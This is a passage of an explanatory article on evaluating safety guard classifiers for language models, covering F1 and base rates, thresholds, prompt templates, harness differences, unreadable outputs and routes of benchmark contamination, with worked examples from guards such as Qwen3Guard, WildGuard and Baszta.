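# Evaluating safety guard classifiers: comparable scores, contamination, policy scope and prospective tests

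## What does a safety guard classifier decide, and what does its score measure?

A safety guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe under some policy. It is separate from the assistant it protects, which is usually a large language model (LLM) that chats with users or carries out tasks. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, so a guard provides a second check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as one layer of defence among several. Guards come with published scores, most often a single number called F1, which people use to choose between them. Its meaning depends on the decision the guard had to make, the test items, and how rare harmful items were among them.

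### Where the guard sits

A guard can read the user's prompt before the assistant answers, so that the surrounding software can block an unsafe request. It can also read the response before the user sees it. Many systems do both, and the two jobs need separate labels because a harmful request followed by a refusal is an unsafe prompt with a safe response. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a third label for whether the response is a refusal. Its example is a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A harm label cannot distinguish a correct answer from a needless refusal here, because both are harmless.

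Some guards check a response while the assistant is still writing it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a Stream version of Qwen3Guard that judges each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears and flags the response once two tokens in a row look unsafe. Its average F1 is about two points lower than that of the version that reads the finished text.

Placing a guard in a working system tests it more directly than scoring its labels. Rao and colleagues put several guards around an assistant called Tulu 2 and sent it 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones, all worded adversarially. The harmful prompts succeeded 79.8% of the time without a guard and 2.4% of the time with WildGuard, which raised refusals of benign prompts from 0.0% to 0.4%. Another guard cut the success rate to 12.4% but raised refusals of benign prompts to 16.0%. WildGuard had some advantage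 here, since the test prompts came from the same research project as the tool that generated its adversarial training prompts.

### What goes in and what comes out

The LLM-based guard goes back to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the codes of the violated categories after "unsafe". The probability it gives to the first word serves as a score between 0 and 1.

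Qwen3Guard, a current guard of the same general kind, has nine harm categories and three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. One of the categories, attempts to override the assistant's instructions, applies only to prompts. To decide which examples to label controversial, the Qwen team trained a stricter and a more lenient model by changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples, ran both on data that neither had trained on, and chose the examples they judged differently.

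Guards with a fixed category list learn the boundaries of each category from labelled examples. OpenAI notes that these traditional classifiers are never given the policy behind the labels and have to infer it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy and the content to judge as inputs at run time, so a video-game forum could write its own rule about posts on cheating and later change it without retraining the model. This approach is slower, and OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

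The SingGuard Team's *SingGuard* (2026) writes the policy-reading task as a function, f(x, P) → (y, z, c), where x is the content, P the active policy, y the verdict, z an optional chain of reasoning, and c the rule that the content broke. Because y depends on P, the same text can have different correct labels under different policies, and harmful content may be correctly labeled safe if P doesn't cover that harm.

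Some guards fall between the two types. Llama Guard already took its category list in the prompt, and users could replace it. Qwen3Guard's text-generating version accepts a policy as context but, according to *AdaGuard* (2026), keeps its fixed categories. For either type, the declared policy is the set of harms and exceptions that the developer says the guard detects, whether in a model card, a taxonomy or a prompt.

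### From verdicts to a score

Scoring starts by sorting every test item by its label and by the guard's verdict. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Benign item | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
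- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that fall on harmful items.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items.

Recall looks only at harmful items and the false-positive rate only at benign ones. Neither moves when a tester changes the proportion of harmful items, so long as the items themselves stay of the same kind. Precision and F1 mix the two groups, and they do move. Take a guard with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and run it on two sets of 2,000 prompts:

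| | Half the prompts harmful | 5% of the prompts harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful / benign | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,900 |
| True positives | 800 | 80 |
| False negatives | 200 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| True negatives | 950 | 1,805 |
| Precision | 0.941 | 0.457 |
| F1 | 0.865 | 0.582 |

The guard is equally good in both columns. In the second, more than half of the prompts it flags are benign, because benign prompts are so much more common. Yet accuracy rises from 87.5% to 94.25%, and a guard that flagged nothing would reach 95% in that column. If π is the harmful share of prompts, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π), so anyone who knows r and f can calculate the F1 for any mix.

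Low shares of harmful items are realistic. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that 7.10% of prompts sampled from a public chatbot were toxic. Benchmarks are often far more balanced, which inflates F1. A rule that flags every item has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of harmful items, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), which rises with π.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 prompts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 score of 0.71, and eight of the 14 guards scored lower. The paper ranks guards by recall because it considers a missed harm worse than a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranks first with 84% recall, but its false-positive rate is about 46%, according to the paper's confusion matrix. That false-positive rate is somewhat uncertain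 because every benign prompt came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and was labelled using another classifier's toxicity score. Some of the false alarms may be borderline text on which the two classifiers disagree. Even so, recall is of very little use without a false-positive rate, because a guard can raise its recall by flagging more prompts.

### Thresholds and curves

To turn a guard's scores into verdicts, someone picks a threshold and flags everything that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The chosen threshold, or an equivalent decision rule, is the guard's operating point.

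Qwen3Guard's operating point depends on how the user treats its "controversial" label, which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode as safe. On ToxicChat's prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode (guard papers often multiply F1 by 100). On Aegis, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks, but this uses the better mode for each benchmark, which nobody running a real service could do. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, a point below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, in the same table. Harsh and colleagues found that counting controversial as safe lowered Qwen3Guard's recall from 84% (first place) to 47% (tenth), while raising its precision from 69% to 89%.

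The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which makes it one way to judge the scores without choosing a threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the share of harmful items, but it averages over thresholds that no one would use, so a guard can have a high AUROC and still flag too many benign prompts at the recall its user needs.

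Inan and colleagues preferred the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does depend on the share of harmful examples. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945 for prompts in its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. The second figure is better than it looks, because a random ranking would get roughly 0.07 at ToxicChat's overall rate of toxic prompts. Both areas need graded scores, so the Llama Guard team could not compute AUPRC for GPT-4, which gave them verdicts without probabilities.

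### Averages

F1 normally refers to the unsafe class. Some papers instead report macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. Micro F1 pools the counts from both classes before computing the score, which makes it equal to accuracy on a safe/unsafe test. For the 2,000 verdicts in the 5% column above, the F1 for the unsafe class is 0.58, the macro F1 is 0.78 and the micro F1 is 0.94.

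The same choice comes up when a paper combines several datasets. Harsh and colleagues pooled four, which range from 103 prompts to 67,521. Qwen3Guard has the highest pooled recall at 0.84, while MD-Judge has 0.71. If each dataset gets equal weight, Qwen3Guard drops to 0.82 and MD-Judge rises to 0.89. Qwen3Guard would then rank last among the five guards for which the paper prints recall by dataset, mostly because its recall was only 55% on one set of 154 prompts. Both averages are correct, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

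### The test sets that recur

A handful of public datasets turn up in most guard papers, and "unsafe" means something a little different in each.

- ToxicChat has 10,166 real prompts to a public chatbot from spring 2023. Four researchers labelled prompts as toxic or not by majority, after an automatic filter had set aside the prompts it found clearly harmless, and a second label marks attempts to trick the chatbot into toxic output.
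- WildGuardTest, the test half of the WildGuard project's data, began as 1,725 synthetic prompt-response pairs. Three annotators judged each pair for a harmful prompt, a harmful response and a refusal, and agreed only moderately on the two harm labels.
- Aegis 2.0, from Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, has 34,248 samples, 1,984 of them for testing. The prompt label is a human majority vote on the whole exchange. The response label follows that vote if it was "safe", and otherwise comes from three LLMs voting.
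- JailbreakBench is a collection of harmful requests with benign counterparts, built for testing attacks on assistants. Its label describes what the request is after.
- XSTest is the best known of the over-refusal sets. These contain benign prompts that look dangerous, through double meanings or figures of speech for instance, and a flag on one of them is a false positive.

On a set with only benign items, recall is undefined and the false-positive rate is the only result. Harsh and colleagues treat every prompt in HarmBench, another common benchmark, as unsafe. With only harmful items, the false-positive rate is undefined, precision is always 1, and a guard that flags everything gets a perfect F1.

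### What a score leaves open

Even when a score is clearly defined and its mix of items is known, four questions remain. One is whether the procedure was the same for every guard in the comparison, including how a label like "controversial" was handled.

Another factor is whether the guard was trained on the test items or on similar data. ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0 and the WildGuard data each include a training portion drawn from the same pool as the test items, and developers use such portions. SingGuard, for example, was trained on the training or development splits of dataset families that were also used to evaluate it, though the official test splits were held out.

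Then there is the question of whether the item was the guard's job. MetaHateBERT, a detector of hate speech, came last in Harsh and colleagues' comparison with a recall of 16% over eight kinds of harm, most of which it was never meant to find. (It caught only 20% of the hate speech too, so scope is at best part of the explanation.)

Finally, a classifier's results may not carry over to new material. Lin and colleagues trained the same small model separately on six older toxicity datasets, drawn largely from outside chatbot use, and tested each version on ToxicChat. The best version reached an F1 of 51.6, compared with 72.1 when the model was trained on ToxicChat's own training half.

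## When can two published scores be compared?

Two published scores are comparable when the guards are the only important difference between them. That condition often fails, because the same guard can get very different scores on what looks like the same test. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran a Qwen3Guard of that size on ToxicChat and got 58. The highest ToxicChat score among the 15 guards in their main comparison was 61, so a badly configured Qwen3Guard probably doesn't fully explain the low score. The two teams may have used different releases of the dataset or different rules for the controversial label, but readers can't tell from the scores alone.

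### What has to match

The list below covers the conditions that most often differ. A harness is the code that formats the inputs, runs the guard and parses its verdicts. A prompt template is the fixed text the harness puts around each item to tell the guard what to judge and how to answer.

| Condition | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and split | The same release, and the same portion of it |
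| Rows scored | The same items, after any removal of duplicates, training overlaps or failed runs |
| Label mapping | One rule for turning the dataset's labels and the guard's categories into safe or unsafe |
| Metric | The same formula, for the same class, with the same averaging |
| Operating point | Thresholds chosen in the same way on the same data, or set to give the same false-positive rate |
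| Prompt template | One rule for choosing templates, usually each guard's own |
| Harness | The same code, in the same version |
| Unusable outputs | The same treatment of answers that contain no readable verdict |

The template is the only item that may be unfair to keep identical across guards, because developers train guards on their own templates. A tester can still use the same rule to choose the template for every guard.

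Mozilla's any-guardrail library, which runs many different guards through a common interface, implements most of this list in software. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the library stores each score with its dataset, dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness. It treats two scores as comparable only if all these fields match, and it never ranks scores from different groups in the same column. This separates results on ToxicChat's 1123 release (November 2023) from results on the 0124 release (January 2024), and an F1 at the best possible threshold from an F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Missing scores appear as a dash, not 0. The library also tags each score as copied from a publication or measured by Mozilla, and flags guards that were trained on the dataset.

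Two of the library's entries show the scheme at work. Mozilla's page *gpt oss safeguard* lists an F1 of 0.825 for that guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and *wild guard* lists 0.816 for WildGuard. The metric, threshold policy and harness version are the same, so the software would put the two in one column. Both entries give the dataset revision as "unspecified", though, and two unspecified revisions count as equal whether or not the rows were the same. (Here one harness version produced both numbers, so they probably were.)

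The scheme has a bigger gap when scores are copied from elsewhere. The documentation's sample record describes a number from a developer's model card, and its harness field reads "published:model-card". Scores from two developers who ran entirely different code could both have that value in the harness field. The record also has no separate field for the template, the number of rows scored or the treatment of unusable outputs, so a reader has to trust that the harness version fixes all three. The scheme is still much stricter than the usual practice of copying numbers from several papers into one table.

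### Rows and labels

Two scores reported on the same dataset may cover different rows. Oblakov and colleagues scored only one split of ToxicChat, 5,083 of its 10,166 prompts. Their own two harnesses also score different numbers of rows from the Aegis 2.0 response set, 813 in one and 852 in the other. The 39 extra rows are all benign, so they can change F1 but not recall.

Sometimes a team has a good reason to change the test set. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a small Polish guard model and tested it on a public cyberbullying detection set of 1,000 posts. They found that 149 of the posts were also in their training data, removed them, and got an F1 of 0.671 on the other 851. They describe this as in the range of classifiers built for the task, which score about 0.68 on the public leaderboard. Removing the overlap was right, but the two figures presumably come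 from different sets of posts, so they can show only that the classifiers perform roughly similarly.

How a classifier's categories are mapped to a benchmark's labels can affect its score more than the choice of test rows. Baszta flags five categories separately: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. HateCheck-PL is a Polish test of hate-speech detection with many deliberate near-misses, such as posts that quote hateful language to condemn it. With the same model and rows, Baszta's F1 is 0.644 and its false-positive rate is 33.4% if only the hate flag counts. If a flag in any category counts, the F1 rises to 0.710 and the false-positive rate to 57.8%.

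Górski and colleagues found an even larger effect for the smallest Qwen3Guard on BAN-PL, a set of Polish social media posts that moderators either removed or left up. With "controversial" counted as safe, the F1 was 0.263. Counting it as unsafe raised the F1 to 0.623 and the false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. (Whether a guard's policy covers such posts at all is a separate question.)

A score labelled only "F1" can be ambiguous. Oblakov and colleagues use "harm-F1", "combined-F1" and macro F1. The first two have the same formula for the unsafe class, but their names indicate different harnesses and sometimes different rows.

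### Tuned against untuned

The *Baszta* report gives an unusually clear example of how thresholds can put one guard ahead of another. Górski and colleagues compared their guard with Sójka, a Polish guard of about the same size with the same five categories, on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts. Each category has its own threshold, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five categories' F1 scores.

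The team used part of the benchmark to rescale Baszta's probabilities and choose its thresholds, then scored it on the remaining prompts. They first compared the result with Sójka's published score at its default threshold of 0.5. Later they tuned Sójka's thresholds too, on the same prompts they had used to tune Baszta.

| | Baszta, macro F1 | Sójka, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tuned | 0.493 (348 prompts) | 0.619 (520 prompts) |
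| Only Baszta tuned | 0.699 (348 prompts) | 0.619 (520 prompts) |
| Both tuned | 0.712 (333 prompts) | 0.782 (333 prompts) |

Baszta leads only in the middle row. With both guards tuned, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.263 to +0.046, which is too wide to support a lead for either one. Much of the width comes from the rare categories. Only four of the 520 prompts count as vulgar, but that category makes up a fifth of the macro average, so a couple of verdicts can change the average substantially. Górski and colleagues conclude that their original lead came from the choice of thresholds.

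They also report micro F1, which looks far more precise. Here it pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all five categories, so it no longer equals accuracy. With both tuned, Baszta scores 0.929 and Sójka 0.903, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. But a rule that labels every prompt "crime" and nothing else scores 0.910, which is higher than Sójka's score.

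The 333 test prompts have 375 positive labels, 322 of them for crime. A rule that labels every prompt as crime gets those 322 right, wrongly flags the other 11 prompts, and misses the 53 labels in other categories. Its micro F1 is 2 × 322 / (2 × 322 + 11 + 53) = 0.910. On this metric, Sójka scores slightly lower than the rule and Baszta scores less than two points higher. The rule's macro F1 is only 0.197, because it scores zero in four of the five categories. A trivial rule's score takes a minute to calculate, and here it changes how to interpret a statistically significant result.

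Tuning both guards on the same data makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting thresholds may be useless in practice. Gadzi Język contains no safe prompts, so tuning on it did not penalise false alarms. Baszta's threshold for crime fell to 0.025, at which Baszta flags every safe text as crime. Retuning Baszta on a mixed set with plenty of safe text cut its false-positive rate on safe text to 5.5%, but also lowered its macro F1 on all of Gadzi Język to 0.496.

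The ranking also reverses on HateCheck-PL. Baszta's F1 of 0.644 is higher than Sójka's 0.527 at Sójka's default threshold. When both guards' thresholds are tuned on the same mixed set, Sójka's F1 is higher, at 0.767, but its false-positive rate is 66.1%, twice Baszta's. The same tuning procedure put the two guards at very different operating points, which F1 alone doesn't show.

### Matching the false-positive rate

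An alternative is to set each guard's threshold so that both flag the same share of benign items, then compare how many harmful items each one catches. This requires a false-positive rate for both guards, which developers often don't publish. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) collected published results for detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override an assistant's instructions) and related attacks. F1 and recall were the most common metrics, and the false-positive rate was the least common.

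Goehausen and Sousa evaluated Gate, their own company's detector. Where a rival had published a false-positive rate on a dataset, they adjusted Gate's threshold to match it. On ilion-bench, a benchmark of 400 prompts, Gate's F1 was 74.6% at its standard threshold, compared with 85.2% for the best rival. Gate's F1 rose to 83.6% when its threshold was set to match that rival's false-positive rate of 7.9%, so most of the gap came from where the threshold was set.

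The method has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. The matched threshold was chosen on the same rows used for scoring, which slightly inflates Gate's score. The commercial detector Lakera Guard had no published false-positive rate for three of the datasets, so the paper assumes 1%. The results table should include unfavourable matched comparisons, but it omits those with other rivals whenever matching would have lowered Gate's score, so readers mostly see the cases where matching helped. On one dataset, the best rival had an F1 of 88.0%, but the matched line compares Gate with a different rival that scored 61.5%.

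### Templates

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the template affects accuracy by running five guards on the same 1,445 prompts with seven templates. Six templates followed the formats of particular guards, and the seventh was a minimal generic instruction. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Guard | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range (points) |
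|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma-2B ranks third of the five guards with its best template and last with the generic one. A tester who wrote one simple instruction for every guard would therefore have produced a different ranking from a tester who chose templates more carefully, and both could have said they treated the guards equally.

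None of the five guards did best with its own template. Most of those differences are too small to mean much, since Young ran each prompt once with some randomness in the output. His main results for the same guards differ from the own-template figures by up to 0.8 points, which is nearly as large as the whole range for Qwen3Guard. The results for ShieldGemma and Nemotron are harder to explain by chance.

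A template also specifies whether the guard is judging a user's words or an assistant's. Oblakov and colleagues scored assistants' responses as if a user had written them, without including the original request, although they recommend the ordinary user-and-assistant format for real use. Switching to that format on the Aegis 2.0 responses lowered macro F1 from 0.807 to 0.799. The change is small, but they tested the recommended format on only this one English dataset, so their other response scores come from a format they don't recommend.

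### The same guard in two harnesses

Oblakov and colleagues scored their guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, on the same 945 Russian responses in both of their harnesses. One harness had run all the guards in their comparison, while the other was for internal tests. The weights were identical, but the software that served the model was different. The F1 was 0.756 in the comparison harness and 0.671 in the internal one. Their reported error rates are enough to recover the counts:

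| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged (of 61) | 51 | 50 |
| Benign responses flagged (of 884) | 23 | 38 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |
| Recall | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

Fifteen more false positives and one more miss account for the entire drop in F1. The false-positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%. F1 fell so much because just 6.5% of the responses were harmful.

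The same two harnesses also scored 6,355 altered requests, of which 43% were harmful. The internal harness produced 25 more false positives and 15 fewer misses, yet its F1 was 0.852, compared with 0.853 for the other harness. Similar F1 scores on a balanced test therefore don't show that two harnesses give the same verdicts, because extra false positives can be offset by fewer misses. Nor do they show that the harnesses will agree on a test with few harmful items.

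An 8.5-point gap is larger than many differences that developers present as improvements. If the two scores had appeared in different papers under different model names, readers would probably have concluded that one guard was better.

### Answers without a verdict

Guards that generate their verdicts as text sometimes produce output with no readable verdict. In Young's template test, his parser could not read a verdict in between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs. A tester can count such an output as an error, count it as a flag, or drop the item.

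Recall can depend heavily on how a study counts outputs with no clear verdict. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. The remaining 37.6% were neither, apparently because the parser found no verdict in the model's output. Counting them as misses gives a recall of about 50%, and dropping them gives 80%. If the surrounding software blocks every prompt without a clear verdict, recall is 87.5%, but 34.3% of benign prompts are blocked too.

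A test should handle these outputs the way the working system will, because that system has to do something with them. It should also report how many there are, so that readers with a different system can recalculate the score. Some may come from the tester's own parsing rules, which Young notes could have introduced errors in his test.

Oblakov and colleagues drop items for which a guard gives no usable verdict. They ran 35 guards on 44 datasets, and 81 of the 1,540 combinations are missing some items, up to 24.6% of the dataset. They acknowledge that dropping items can raise a guard's score but never lower it, compared with counting each failure as an error. The scores may therefore favor guards that fail more often.

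One score is missing, WildGuard's on a set of Russian responses. The team left that set out of WildGuard's average for that group of datasets, which came to 0.834. They use a harmonic mean, so entering zero would have made the whole average zero. Mozilla's rule that a missing score is never 0 avoids the same mistake, but leaving the set out means that WildGuard's average covers fewer tests than the other classifiers' averages.

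### Copying a score or running the guard again

Copying published scores is acceptable when they all come from one source that ran every guard in the same way. Copying a score is also acceptable if it is labeled as the developer's claim. If two guards differ by 40 points on the same dataset and metric, a small difference in procedure is unlikely to reverse their order. The examples above suggest considerable caution about gaps under ten points, and sometimes about larger ones.

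Goehausen and Sousa compare Gate with its rivals using the rivals' published scores. They say they didn't rerun the rivals because dataset versions, splits and preprocessing all differ. Those differences explain why a rerun might not reproduce a published score, but they are an equally good reason to doubt the comparison with Gate. Goehausen and Sousa call a result "within noise" when the rival's score falls inside the confidence interval around Gate's score. These intervals account for chance in the choice of rows, but not for a different dataset release or template. Goehausen and Sousa sensibly mark the scores that rivals reported for themselves and treat them as upper bounds.

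Guards need to be rerun when the published results lack a metric that the comparison needs, when only one guard had its thresholds tuned, or when the original test data are private. Górski and colleagues reran Sójka for the last reason. Its developers had compared it with other guards on 3,000 private prompts from real users. They judged each guard's flags by that guard's own categories and did not report recall. Sójka's precision was 77.7%, against 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard. Górski and colleagues ran both guards on a public set of translated prompts, where HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.816 and Sójka 0.475. Harmful prompts were rare in the private set but made up 43.7% of the public one. Górski and colleagues accept both results as correct for their own data, but neither result could be used in place of the other.

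Reruns have their own bias, because the person doing the rerun usually knows one guard much better than the rest. Each guard needs an adapter, a piece of code that supplies its template and settings and reads its verdicts. A mistake in the adapter can lower the score and make the guard look weak. Oblakov and colleagues used each guard's published format and still warn that a surprisingly low score for a rival may be due to an adapter error. In their results, the 4-billion-parameter version of SingGuard scores 0.634 overall, compared with 0.755 for the 2-billion-parameter version. The larger model may be worse, but its adapter is worth rechecking.

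The best check on a rival guard is to reproduce a score its developer has published, using the same dataset and settings, before running new tests. If the result is far off, the tester should find out why before ranking that guard. Open models make this easier. Górski and colleagues could compute Sójka's probabilities for all 520 prompts in Gadzi Język, and confirmed row by row that the correct labels matched their own. Publishing every guard's verdict on every row would let others rescore the results with a different label mapping or treatment of unusable outputs.

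Independent testers have less reason to favour one guard, but they still have to choose configurations. Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, averages guards' F1 scores over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It produces the page in partnership with NVIDIA, which also develops guards. The comparison includes OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, prompted to act as guards. Artificial Analysis labels those rows as an exploratory baseline, separate from official safety-classifier configurations. Without that label, a reader could think a low score from an improvised prompt measured the performance of OpenAI's actual guard.

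## How can a guard have been exposed to a benchmark, and how is that found?

Even when two guards are run through the same harness, on the same rows and at matched thresholds, one may have learned from the test. Exposure is any route by which a benchmark's items, labels, sources or results could have influenced a guard. Contamination is the narrower case in which test items, or close copies of them, entered the guard's training data. A developer can therefore truthfully report no contamination even if the benchmark strongly influenced the guard's training in other ways.

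### The routes

The table lists the routes roughly from strongest to weakest. Some let a guard memorise benchmark items and recall their labels. Others only make the test in-distribution, meaning its items resemble the guard's training examples more closely than most users' prompts will.

| Route | What reaches the guard | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows in training | The items, usually with labels | Memorisation |
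| Near-copies and translations | The same content in other words | Memorisation |
| Sibling split | Other items from the same pool, with the same labelling rules | In-distribution test |
| Shared source material | Texts or templates behind the items | Mostly in-distribution, with some memorisation |
| Imitation | Synthetic examples written to resemble the benchmark | In-distribution test |
| Repeated use | Test scores that guide the choice of model or threshold | Lucky results and a threshold that suits the test |
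| Base-model pretraining | Whatever was on the public web | Either, usually weakly |

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat reworded and translated items as direct exposure, like verbatim copies. They ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. They also cite an experiment where training a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items raised its score to GPT-4's level. Translation matters for guards because developers often build non-English test sets from English ones. For example, the Polish set Gadzi Język is drawn from a public English collection of harmful requests, so training a guard on the English originals may expose it to the test in another language.

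Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy has four other types. Derivative exposure comes from the documents behind an item, temporal exposure from later events that settled its answer, and distributional exposure from the general pattern of the items. Acquired exposure happens during the test itself, when a system looks up the answers. The temporal and acquired types mainly concern forecasting questions and agents with tools, and matter less for a guard that reads a text and returns a verdict. Their central claim is that a private test set prevents only direct exposure. The types are hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used them to assess what published documents disclosed, their median agreement was a weighted kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

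The sibling split is probably the most common route in guard papers, and developers often disclose it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains three versions of a guard called LR-Guard, one each on Aegis 2.0, the WildGuard data and ToxicChat, and tests on those same datasets. This is ordinary machine-learning practice and needn't involve any memorised rows. But the guard learns how one group of annotators labelled the data, which gives it an advantage over guards trained on other datasets. Its score then measures how well it learned that dataset's rules.

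Cross-validation can create the same advantage less visibly. Goehausen and Sousa combined 16 public benchmarks, split the rows into five parts, and scored each part with a version of Gate trained on the other four. Each version had therefore trained on other rows from nearly every benchmark it was scored on. The rival guards may have had no such training when their published scores were measured. Goehausen and Sousa also tested Gate on one whole benchmark at a time, leaving that benchmark out of training. Its score on ilion-bench was well below its average across these held-out benchmarks.

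Training data can imitate a benchmark's style without copying its text, and a search for copied text won't find this. Górski and colleagues noticed that the prompts in Gadzi Język are commands to an assistant, while most of Baszta's training texts were statements, so they generated synthetic commands in the same style. In one configuration, removing all the synthetic data lowered macro F1 on the benchmark from 0.633 to 0.472. They report that F1 for the crime category rose from 0.675 to 0.985 after they added 340 synthetic crime prompts, but flagging every prompt as crime would score the same.

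Testing on the same benchmark repeatedly can raise a guard's reported score even if none of the benchmark enters the training data. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a guard, all truly 80% accurate, and tests each on 500 prompts. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The best of ten independent results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the developer would report nearly 83%. Real versions of one guard share many of their errors, which shrinks the effect. Górski and colleagues selected their best model on Gadzi Język and warn that this biases its score there. Three of their configurations scored within 5.1 points of one another on each of four other benchmarks, and they conclude that what separated the configurations on Gadzi Język didn't carry over.

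Pretraining is the hardest route to rule out, because most guards start from a language model that someone else trained. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. It counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the item's full question and reference answer without having been shown them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1%. A guard's developer can therefore inherit exposure without knowing it, although these were general benchmarks and the result doesn't show that base models have memorised ToxicChat or Aegis.

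### When the developer is behind the test

A guard has vendor exposure to a benchmark if its developer trained or tuned the guard on it, or wrote, selected or sponsored it. A developer who writes a test will naturally cover the harms and phrasings the guard was built for. Oblakov and colleagues wrote three of the 19 benchmark groups in the main comparison of their guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The guard ranks third of 35 on all 19 groups and fifth on the 16 public ones.

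*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard against threats to AI agents and a test of more than 93,000 samples. The team used the same four-stage process to generate the training and test data, but wrote separate prompt templates for the test and deleted test samples that nearly duplicated a training sample. Those steps address copying, but the test is still in-distribution because it shares its risk categories and generation method with the training data. All four sizes of the guard have an F1 of at least 94% on this test, 6 to 12 points ahead of the strongest rival.

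The SingGuard team also adapted 3,435 samples from five public datasets, on which its largest model has an F1 of 91.3%. The small drop from its F1 on the team's own test of user queries understates how much of its lead over a trivial rule the guard has lost, because harmful items are more common in the adapted set. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 80.5% on the adapted set, compared with 63.5% on the team's own test. The team calls the adapted set fully independent of the training data. The original datasets were built separately, but the team kept only the items that fitted its own risk categories and labelled them by the same vote of seven models it had used for its own test.

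Sponsorship and selective reporting are harder to measure. A sponsor may influence which datasets, rivals or metrics appear without changing any scores. A developer can run ten public benchmarks and report only the best six results. Neither practice shows up in the training data, so only disclosure can reveal it.

### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to a guard's training data can look for the test items directly. The usual audit moves from strict to looser matching, then measures how much the matched items affect the score.

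The auditor first normalises the text, typically by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces, so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. The auditor then looks for exact matches, usually by comparing hashes (short codes computed from each text). Exact matching is fast and easy to interpret, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed. It can also find matches that don't matter. In two of Oblakov and colleagues' Russian test sets, the only exact matches were three two-word greetings.

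The next step looks for shared runs of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and G(x) is the set of n-grams in a text x. The containment of a test item t in a training text d is

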